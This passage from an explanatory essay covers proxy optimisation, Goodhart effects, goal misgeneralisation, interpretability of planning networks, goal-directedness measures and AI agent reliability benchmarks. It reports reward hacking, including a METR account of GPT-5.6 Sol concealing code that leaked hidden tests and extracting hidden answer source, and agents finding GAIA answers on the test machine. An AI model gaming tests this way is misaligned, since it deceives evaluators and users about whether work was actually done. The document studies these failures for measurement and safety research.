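The next table shows what happens when a system picks the highest-scoring option from increasingly large sets, with both variances equal to 1. The last column gives the result for a system that chooses by the true values instead.

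| Number of options | Expected score of the choice | Expected true value | Expected true value with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The chosen option's score overstates its true value, and the gap grows from about 1.1 points to about 3.4 as the amount of search increases. With errors of this kind, a flawed proxy makes search less effective, but more search still leads to better choices.

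### When the error has a heavy tail

That result depends on how rare large errors are. Under a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that a score of 4 is much more likely to come from two moderate contributions than from one large one. A true value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 4.

Some quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1, and the true value is still normal. An option that scores 30 then has an expected true value of about 0.1, and one that scores 300 has an expected true value of about 0.01. High scores are now almost entirely error, so searching harder finds larger errors.

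Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both patterns in general form in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value a much lighter one, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

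They were mainly interested in how developers train language models on human preferences. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers usually add a penalty, based on the KL divergence, that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting point.

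The penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves exactly as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces an answer with an erroneous score of 10,000 or more. Its average score rises by at least 10. With the tail described above, the original model would have produced such an answer once in 100 million attempts, and raising that rate to once in 1,000 adds only about 0.01 units of KL divergence. If the errors were normally distributed, the original model would practically never have produced such an answer, and the same change would add tens of thousands of units.

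Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the distribution of scores, not of errors. Future reward models could also differ.

Even with light tails, the favourable theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. For example, a writer has ten hours to spend on a report. Each hour of checking facts adds 1 to both the report's true value and its score, while each hour of polishing adds 2 to the score and nothing to the value. If the writer divides the time equally, the report scores 15 and is worth 5. Spending all ten hours on polishing gives the highest possible score, 20, but leaves the report worth 0. None of the errors are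 extreme, but the value falls as the score rises because checking and polishing compete for the same hours.

Training can show the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which language models trained on a flawed reward improved at first, but did worse by the true measure once training had taken them too far from where they started.

### Good surprises and bad ones

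When Deep Blue gave up its queen, Anna concluded that she was losing. Shin had a similar experience in the first game of the Seoul match. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move was one people rarely play. Shin thought it might have been a mistake worth about one point, but it made a month of his preparation useless, and he eventually resigned. A spectator who wanted KataGo to win had no reason to worry about the odd move.

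Such a spectator did not need to worry, because KataGo's objective, like Deep Blue's, was to win. When a strong optimiser has the wrong objective, an unexpected action shows only that it has found something that scores well on that objective.

Suppose a system repairs a program, a job that normally takes several hundred lines of changes, and returns a three-line change that passes every test. Suppose also that one such job in 100 has a short solution that people have missed, and that in two in 100 a short change can pass the tests without fixing the fault. If the system finds whichever of these exists, the odds are two to one that its change doesn't fix the fault. The odds stay the same if a more capable system finds both kinds of change more often, and only better tests would improve them.

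With heavy-tailed errors, a higher score can mean a lower expected true value. In the earlier example, the expected true value fell from 0.1 to 0.01 as the score rose from 30 to 300. Someone who sees a result that looks far too good should therefore check the measure before trusting the result, just as Kasparov should have allowed for a fault in Deep Blue.

### Reward hacking

Scoring well by means the designers didn't intend is called *reward hacking*. In a well-known early case from 2016, a program trained to play a racing video game got a high score without ever finishing the course. By 2026, language models were taking shortcuts in software work, and this had become a problem for the people trying to measure the models.

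The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

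METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. How METR treats such attempts greatly changes its estimate of the model's time horizon.

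| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

To see how the same attempts can support such different estimates, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It cheats on eight, and of the other 12 it succeeds on six and fails on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the horizon if cheating counts as failure and shorter if it counts as success. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative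 long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thinks the model is not much more capable than its best competitors, based partly on other test results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

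The best figure to use depends on the forecast. A company that needs a task done as described should count cheating as failure, since a program that merely passes the tests is no use to it. But counting this way may understate what the model could do, because some of the attempts that METR marked as failures might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available. Someone worried about what the model could achieve with an aim of its own would want to know about those attempts, and about the skill that went into the cheating. The 270-hour figure doesn't measure what the model could achieve either, since finding an answer in a hidden file may take very little of the ability that the task was meant to test.

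METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the measured rate depends partly on the test. And METR can count only the cheating it detects. If a later model appeared to cheat less, its developers may have trained it to do the work as intended, or it may have learned to hide its shortcuts better. Counting detected cases can't separate these explanations, because they differ in what outcome the model is pursuing.

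## Identifying the goal of a system that was trained

Anyone with Deep Blue's code could find the machine's goal by reading it, but no line of code specifies the goal of a neural network that acquired its skill in training. The network's program multiplies and adds a long list of parameters, and much the same program could play chess, steer a robot or write verse, depending on the parameters.

The objective that the developers wrote down for training is a natural guess at the network's goal, and it is often close. When the guess is wrong, the training results may not show the error.

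### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 on a network they had trained to play it. They rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the training levels. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the network still cleared the obstacles easily, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

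Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong outcome. The designers had stated the objective correctly, since they wanted the network to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But on the training levels, a network that steered for the end of the level would have earned exactly the same reward as one that steered for the coin, so the reward could not favour either.

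A longer training record would not have shown whether the network's goal was the coin or the end of the level. Both goals predict success on every training level, so someone who thinks them equally likely should still think so after watching a million flawless levels. A single level with the coin halfway along would be better evidence than all of those, because a network that steers for the end would run past the coin. A network that simply keeps moving right would also run past it, and telling these two networks apart would take a level that doubles back to the left.

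The experimenter also has to think of the rival goals before testing for them. This is easy with a coin and a wall, at least in hindsight. But when a system learns to repair software, passing tests, satisfied users and working programs nearly always occur together, and nobody has a complete list of what else occurred with them in training.

### Reading a plan inside a network

The network's internals may reveal its goal even if its behaviour in training can't. Researchers have made the most progress on this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network, called DRC, that plays Sokoban well without a built-in search procedure or world model. The most studied version has three layers and runs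 through them three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network plans or has only learned many good habits. They guessed that it might store, for each square, the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. They trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers, to predict what will happen at a square from the 32 numbers a layer holds for it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had evidently worked out much of the answer already. The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting.

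A probe can pick up information that a network holds but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the unedited network took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. The network took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. With random patterns of similar size, it took the long route in about 30% of levels on average. Edits to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

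Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on much harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. On average, an edit sent a box in the chosen direction only 49% of the time, partly because the network rarely made a push that would trap the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as working if it could send the box in at least one new direction without trapping it. Once they stopped editing, the network usually dropped the worse plan and formed a better one.

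This recovery is better evidence of a goal than the plan itself, because it resembles the persistence that philosophers looked for in homing torpedoes. The researchers also mention a more mundane explanation. They changed the numbers for only one square, so the rest of the network's activity still represented the old plan and may have restored it.

The same study found that the network sometimes walked in a circle before making a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The circles gave the network more time to compute, though someone judging the moves one by one would have called them wasted.

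Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds the plan. Some of its weights start short path segments at the boxes and targets, and others lengthen each segment one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a segment and erase the part that leads nowhere. Where two segments conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers multiplied the lengthening weights by 1.4, a network that had trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

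The network stores these paths in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square. When the researchers wiped what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

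### What a plan leaves open

Researchers disagree about whether this network searches, meaning that it scores several plans and takes the best. Bush and colleagues saw it form a plan, apparently find a flaw and revise it, and they describe this as an evaluative search. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare plans by value. This makes its goal harder to identify. In a chess program, the obvious place to look is the function that scores positions, but the Sokoban network may have no equivalent. The closest thing anyone has found is the set of weights that start paths at the target squares.

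A decoded plan has the same weakness as a training record. On a CoinRun training level, a perfect reading of the network's plan would show a route to the right-hand end, where the coin also is. To tell which one the network is pursuing, the reader would need to see its plan on a level with the coin somewhere else, and there watching the network play would be enough. Decoding would still give earlier warning, which is valuable if the first wrong move can't be undone.

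The Sokoban researchers also had the advantage of already knowing what a solved puzzle looks like, and they could guess what a plan for one would contain. This mattered because a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect.

Researchers have found evidence of planning in other networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in the network behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, though they did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its language model Claude writes rhyming couplets, and found that it had often chosen the rhyme before starting the second line. In one case, the model was going to end the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal feature for that word, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which also rhymed.

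One would expect a system that steers towards rhymes to reach a rhyme by another route. But this goal came from the request for a poem, and the model would have steered towards something else if given a different request. Much of what a language model pursues comes from its instructions, but reading the prompt may not be enough to identify its goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a small but clear exception in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square, with the whole grid in view as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves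 went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

They also decoded the model's internal map of the grid. The map was coarse. At most about three-quarters of its squares were right, and it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map, so these mistakes may come from a poor map rather than a different goal. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Unlike the Sokoban teams, Arghal and colleagues could not reliably steer the model by editing its activity at a single layer, and nobody has yet shown that the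 model acts on the decoded map.

### Treating a system as if it had a goal

Observers can also infer a system's goal without examining its internals, by asking which goal best predicts what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people do this with one another all the time. Someone could try to predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and will pick a sensible move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He held that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behavior.

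*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The bear may not believe this, but the description helps people guess what bears will do as the climate warms. Such descriptions are most useful for situations that nobody has observed yet, and Bellot and colleagues worked out mathematically how far they can be trusted there.

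They assume that the AI behaves as if it had a world model and chose the best decision according to that model. In the simplest case, the observer also knows what the AI is maximising. An AI is *grounded* in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there, which reasonably describes a system after successful training. The environment then changes. The AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it isn't the best choice under any world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

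### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and maximises the share of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. The AI is grounded, so it predicts exactly how well each treatment works in the training population. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1.

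The population consists of five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can tell them apart. The table shows which treatment works for each type under two world models, first in training and then with the second drug.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
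| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| Recovery with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the AI did and saw in training, but with the second drug they lead to opposite treatments. An observer who has only the training record can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

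The theorem generalises this. Write z for the value that the change imposes (here, blood pressure 1) and c for whatever the AI knows about the case when it decides. Among the training cases in which the AI made decision d, let s_d be the share with both z and c, u_d the average utility of those cases on a scale from 0 to 1, and m_d the share in which the variable had some value other than z. The data then leave a range of possible values for each decision after the change:

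worst(d) = s_d · u_d / (s_d + m_d)

best(d) = (s_d · u_d + m_d) / (s_d + m_d)

Theorem 1 states that a grounded AI is weakly predictable after the change if and only if there are two decisions d and d* such that

worst(d) − best(d*) > 0

The observer can be sure that the AI will reject d* if some other decision would beat it even if all the missing evidence favoured d* and counted against the other decision. The term m_d represents the missing evidence.

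In the medical example the AI knows nothing about individual patients, so both denominators equal 1. Blood pressure was already 1 for 40% of the training population. Patients with that blood pressure who recovered make up 40% of everyone under B and 20% of everyone under A. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens at blood pressure 1. The value for B therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the value for A lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B's worst value minus A's best is −0.4, and A's worst minus B's best is −0.8. Both differences are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

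The result would be different if the new situation had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients already had blood pressure 1, and patients who both had it and recovered made up 80% of all patients under B and 30% of all patients under A. The worst value for B would be 0.8 and the best for A would be 0.4, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B.

In the original example, a forecast of the outcome is no more reliable than a forecast of the choice. If model 1 is true and the AI has model 2, it will choose A and expect 80% of patients to recover. Only 20% will recover, although 80% would have recovered with B. This AI has the goal its designers wanted and was fully competent in training.

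So far the observer has known both the AI's goal and how accurate its model was. The next table shows how the two differences change as Bellot and colleagues weaken these assumptions. The lowest possible value is −1, which means the observer can learn nothing about the choice from the observations.

| What the observer can assume | Worst B minus best A | Worst A minus best B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI predicts training outcomes exactly and maximises recovery | −0.4 | −0.8 |
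| Its predictions may be off by a small amount (a total variation distance of 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It maximises its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient has recovered | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It maximises something with no known connection to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows describe an AI that learned a goal other than the intended one in training, as the CoinRun network did. If the observer knows how closely the two goals match on the training cases, the AI's behaviour still provides some information. If the observer knows nothing about how the goals are related, even a perfect training record is useless for predicting what the AI will do next. The observations are equally uninformative when people know that something about blood pressure will change but not how.

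Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose an AI's decisions count as fair if, according to its own model, a person would have fared just as well had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of decisions and results is compatible with both an AI that believes its decisions are perfectly fair and one that believes they are far from fair.

These are limits on what an observer can *prove*, and they allow for every world model that fits the data, including bizarre ones. A forecaster who considers some models more natural than others could still make a good guess. It also helps to observe the AI in several environments, or to know something about the causes, such as that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. The simplest remedy is to test the AI with the second drug before doctors rely on it, but that requires someone to foresee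 the second drug.

### A score for goal-directedness

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is maximising something. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure of how far that is true, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Under this measure, a system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it maximises that outcome predicts its actions better than random guessing does.

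Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right, each half the time. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes the right way in 80% of trials. Give it a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The method compares this mouse with a family of imaginary mice that choose each move with a probability proportional to

exp(β × utility of the move)

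The number β measures how reliably a mouse picks the better move. A mouse with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always goes to the cheese. With β = ln 2, the two moves get weights of 2 and 1/2, so this mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and best matches the real one. Among all mice that get the cheese equally often, the imaginary ones behave as randomly as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. Using them to model the real mouse therefore requires no assumptions about it except its goal and its success rate.

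The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best match gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts any systematic effect on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score.

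The score doesn't explain why the mouse goes wrong one time in five. It might not care much about cheese, or it might have a poor sense of smell. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed distinguishing these explanations by first measuring what an agent is able to do, then measuring how fully it uses that ability on the task. A mouse that can locate cheese only 80% of the time, but always goes where it thinks the cheese is, would count as fully committed.

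MacDermott and colleagues also tried their measure on an agent that crosses a small grid to a goal beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. They then used the method to search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, and the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

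The measure also can't distinguish goals that coincide. If a lamp always hangs over the cheese, a mouse that never misses scores 0.69 for both cheese and lamps. If the experimenter then hangs the lamp on the opposite side from the cheese in half the trials, and the mouse follows the lamp every time, its score for lamps stays at 0.69 and its score for cheese drops to 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations where it was observed. They also warn that the choice of variables matters greatly. Any system with completely fixed habits gets the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a score for a language model's own text would mean little.

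### The objection that no such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard use the same mouse to argue that the project can't deliver an objective measurement. If the mouse runs to the cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or an end to its hunger. All these descriptions fit, and an observer can always produce another by adding a detail. Goals are even harder to identify when a second mouse competes for the cheese. If one mouse sees its rival turn away, the rival may be bluffing or may just have a bad sense of smell. To predict either mouse, the observer has to model what each thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes impossibly large.

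They don't expect a system's internals to help identify its goal, because networks can realise the same goal in many different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may still be after cheese. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model that an observer chose for it, not a property of the system alone.

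The experiment is the weakest part of this case. It shows that one kind of classifier failed on raw weights, which are hard to interpret. The Sokoban researchers instead watched how a network's activity changed with the board, and found plans that they could read and edit. Running the 1,000 networks on examples of both tasks would probably also have been enough to sort them quite well.

The point about descriptions is stronger, but a measurement can depend on the observer's choice of variables without being arbitrary. Ashby's searchlight swings widely relative to the ground and stays still relative to the aircraft, and anyone can check both. Similarly, two observers who agree on the mouse's options and on what counts as getting the cheese will calculate the same score from the same trials. They would be wrong only if they thought the score showed the mouse's goal under every possible description.

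Rajcic and Søgaard are fairly close to this position. They would accept the measures as useful tools if people state the assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold. They would prefer to put agents into realistic simulations with other agents and observe their behavior, without first deciding what a goal is. This avoids the argument about definitions but not the problem with the coin, because a simulation can distinguish two goals only if it includes a situation where those goals lead to different actions.

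A forecaster doesn't need to know which of two descriptions of a system's goal is right if both predict the same actions in every situation the system will face. For example, a householder with a single piece of cheddar on the table needs to know only that a mouse will go for it. But a shopkeeper who puts out brie hoping to save the cheddar needs to know which of the two the mouse prefers.

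## How consistent current AI agents are

An airline could give a language-model agent the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and find that it approves the refund three times and refuses it twice. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a command that changes a booking, and reading what they return. Even someone who is sure that this agent is trying to follow the policy couldn't tell the next customer whether to expect a refund. Deep Blue's programmers could ignore how its moves varied because its results were steady. To find out whether agents' results are also steady, someone has to run the same tasks repeatedly and compare both the steps and the results.

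In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the refund case to explain why they ran every task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent serves an airline's simulated customers and succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the right state. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

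### Scoring repeated runs

Write p for the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. The *outcome consistency* for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and an agent's score is the average over all its tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Success in 80% of runs gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and success in 50% gives 0. Five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score in this study is 0.04, for a three-to-two split like the airline's.

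Agents with the same success rate can have different outcome consistency scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else.

With only five runs per task, chance makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every task will succeed in all five runs on about a third of tasks. Its consistency score will average about 0.49, instead of the 0.36 that its true success rate implies. Rabanser and colleagues chose a formula that describes the observed runs without correcting for this.

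They also scored *trajectory consistency*, which is how similar the steps are, in two ways. Both compare every pair of runs on a task and subtract the average difference from 1:

consistency of action types = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

consistency of action order = 1 − average normalised edit distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often two runs use each type of action, and is 0 if the proportions are the same. It is the entropy of the two runs' average mix of actions minus the average of their separate entropies. For example, if one run is half searches and half file reads, and the other is all searches, the divergence is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

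On one run, a coding agent might read a file, edit it and then run a test. On another, it might run the test first, then read and edit the file. Both runs use the same actions in the same proportions, so the agent scores 1 for action types. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two changes, so it scores only 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order.

### Steady steps with unsteady results

The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages these scores over the two sets of tasks. The table shows scores for four of the 15 agents and the median for all 15.

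| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Same action types | Same action order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Lowest outcome consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Lowest success rate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Median of all 15 | 52.8% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

An agent gets an outcome consistency of about 0.70 if one run in five ends differently from the other four on nearly half its tasks and all five runs agree on the rest. Even the best score, 0.87, would allow a four-to-one split on a fifth of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it on every run.

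The agent with the highest success rate comes closest to the Deep Blue pattern. Its results are among the steadiest of the 15, although the order of its actions varies more than almost any other agent's. The agent with a success rate of 50.3% repeats the types and order of its actions more consistently than most, but its results vary the most. So an operator who saw it take much the same steps each time would be wrong to expect the same result. In customer service, one wrong amount in an otherwise identical series of tool calls is enough to make the task fail.

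Part of the difference between these two agents comes from the formula. An agent with an 80% success rate can't have an outcome consistency below 0.36, whereas one with a 50% success rate can score 0. The researchers intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one is independent only in the sense that an agent can score 1 at any success rate.

The formula also gives high scores to agents that reliably fail. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of runs on the airline tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports almost the same consistency, 0.761, for the much older Claude 3 Haiku, which succeeded in 20.5% of runs. The three top-ranked agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* answered only 20% to 35% of the questions correctly.

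All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in the types of action they used than in the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and suspect a weakness in planning. Some of the gap is built into the measures, because runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, but the reverse isn't true. The order also often doesn't matter. An agent can book the same seat whether it looks up the customer or the flight first.

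The cost, time and number of calls for a task also varied. The median score for this corresponds roughly to a standard deviation of 30% of the average.

### Where the variation comes from

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a language model picks each piece of text. The researchers set it to zero wherever the model allowed, so that the model would always pick the most probable piece, but the runs still differed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the last digits of a result can change when a busy server adds the same numbers in a different order. If two pieces are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it does afterwards may differ. Agents at higher temperatures would probably be less consistent than these scores suggest.

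The tasks also differed slightly between runs. Web pages change, and a simulated customer may phrase a reply differently. An agent that varies its steps to handle these differences is doing what Ashby's law requires of any regulator. The trajectory scores don't distinguish this useful variation from variation caused by rounding.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. This variation would be harmless if every way worked, as when a strong chess program chooses among four good moves, but some of an agent's ways may fail.

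Consistency varied greatly with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. The airline's tools allow few sensible sequences of actions, while a question about the open web allows thousands. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable overall. It found small improvements on the airline tasks. These results may not apply to models released since May 2026.

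An audit of the test found that agents could reach the correct GAIA answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host the questions. An agent that looked up the answer every time would appear both accurate and consistent. The software also lacked a component for opening one type of spreadsheet, so agents failed every task that needed it, which the formula would have counted as perfect consistency. The team fixed both problems for the final version. It also corrected the outcome formula, which had given 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so the outcome scores in the earlier preprint were too low.

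### Putting an obstacle in the way

William James's test for a fixed goal was to block the path and see whether the traveller finds another. In one series of runs, the researchers did a similar test by making 20% of the agents' tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and similar faults. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their success rate from undisturbed runs.

This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software itself retries an interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would receive an error on about 2% of its calls. An agent that repeated the failed call would usually succeed without having to try a different approach.

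Rewording the instructions hurt performance more. A language model rewrote them as a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and small mistakes but the same meaning. The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original success rates. Several models did markedly worse on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question led to a different web search and then to different sources.

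### Success once and success every time

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2^5) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a 33% chance (0.8^5) of succeeding all five times. A programmer who can test five bug fixes needs only one to work, but an airline using the agent to answer five customers needs all five answers to be right.

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is a measure of what a model can do rather than of what people can depend on. For work that has to succeed more often, METR also calculates an 80% horizon. The two would have a simple relationship if an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work. With a 50% horizon of h, it would complete a task of length t with probability

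0.5^(t/h)

The probability of success is 0.8 when the task length t is 0.32 times the agent's 50% horizon h. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, and it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

Real models don't follow this rule exactly. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, rather than the 19 minutes the rule would give. Tasks that take people equally long differ in difficulty for a model, so it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

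For the same reason, an 80% horizon doesn't show whether a model succeeds four times in five at each task of that length, or always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Retrying a failed task helps only in the first case.

### Is a failure a mistake or a tendency?

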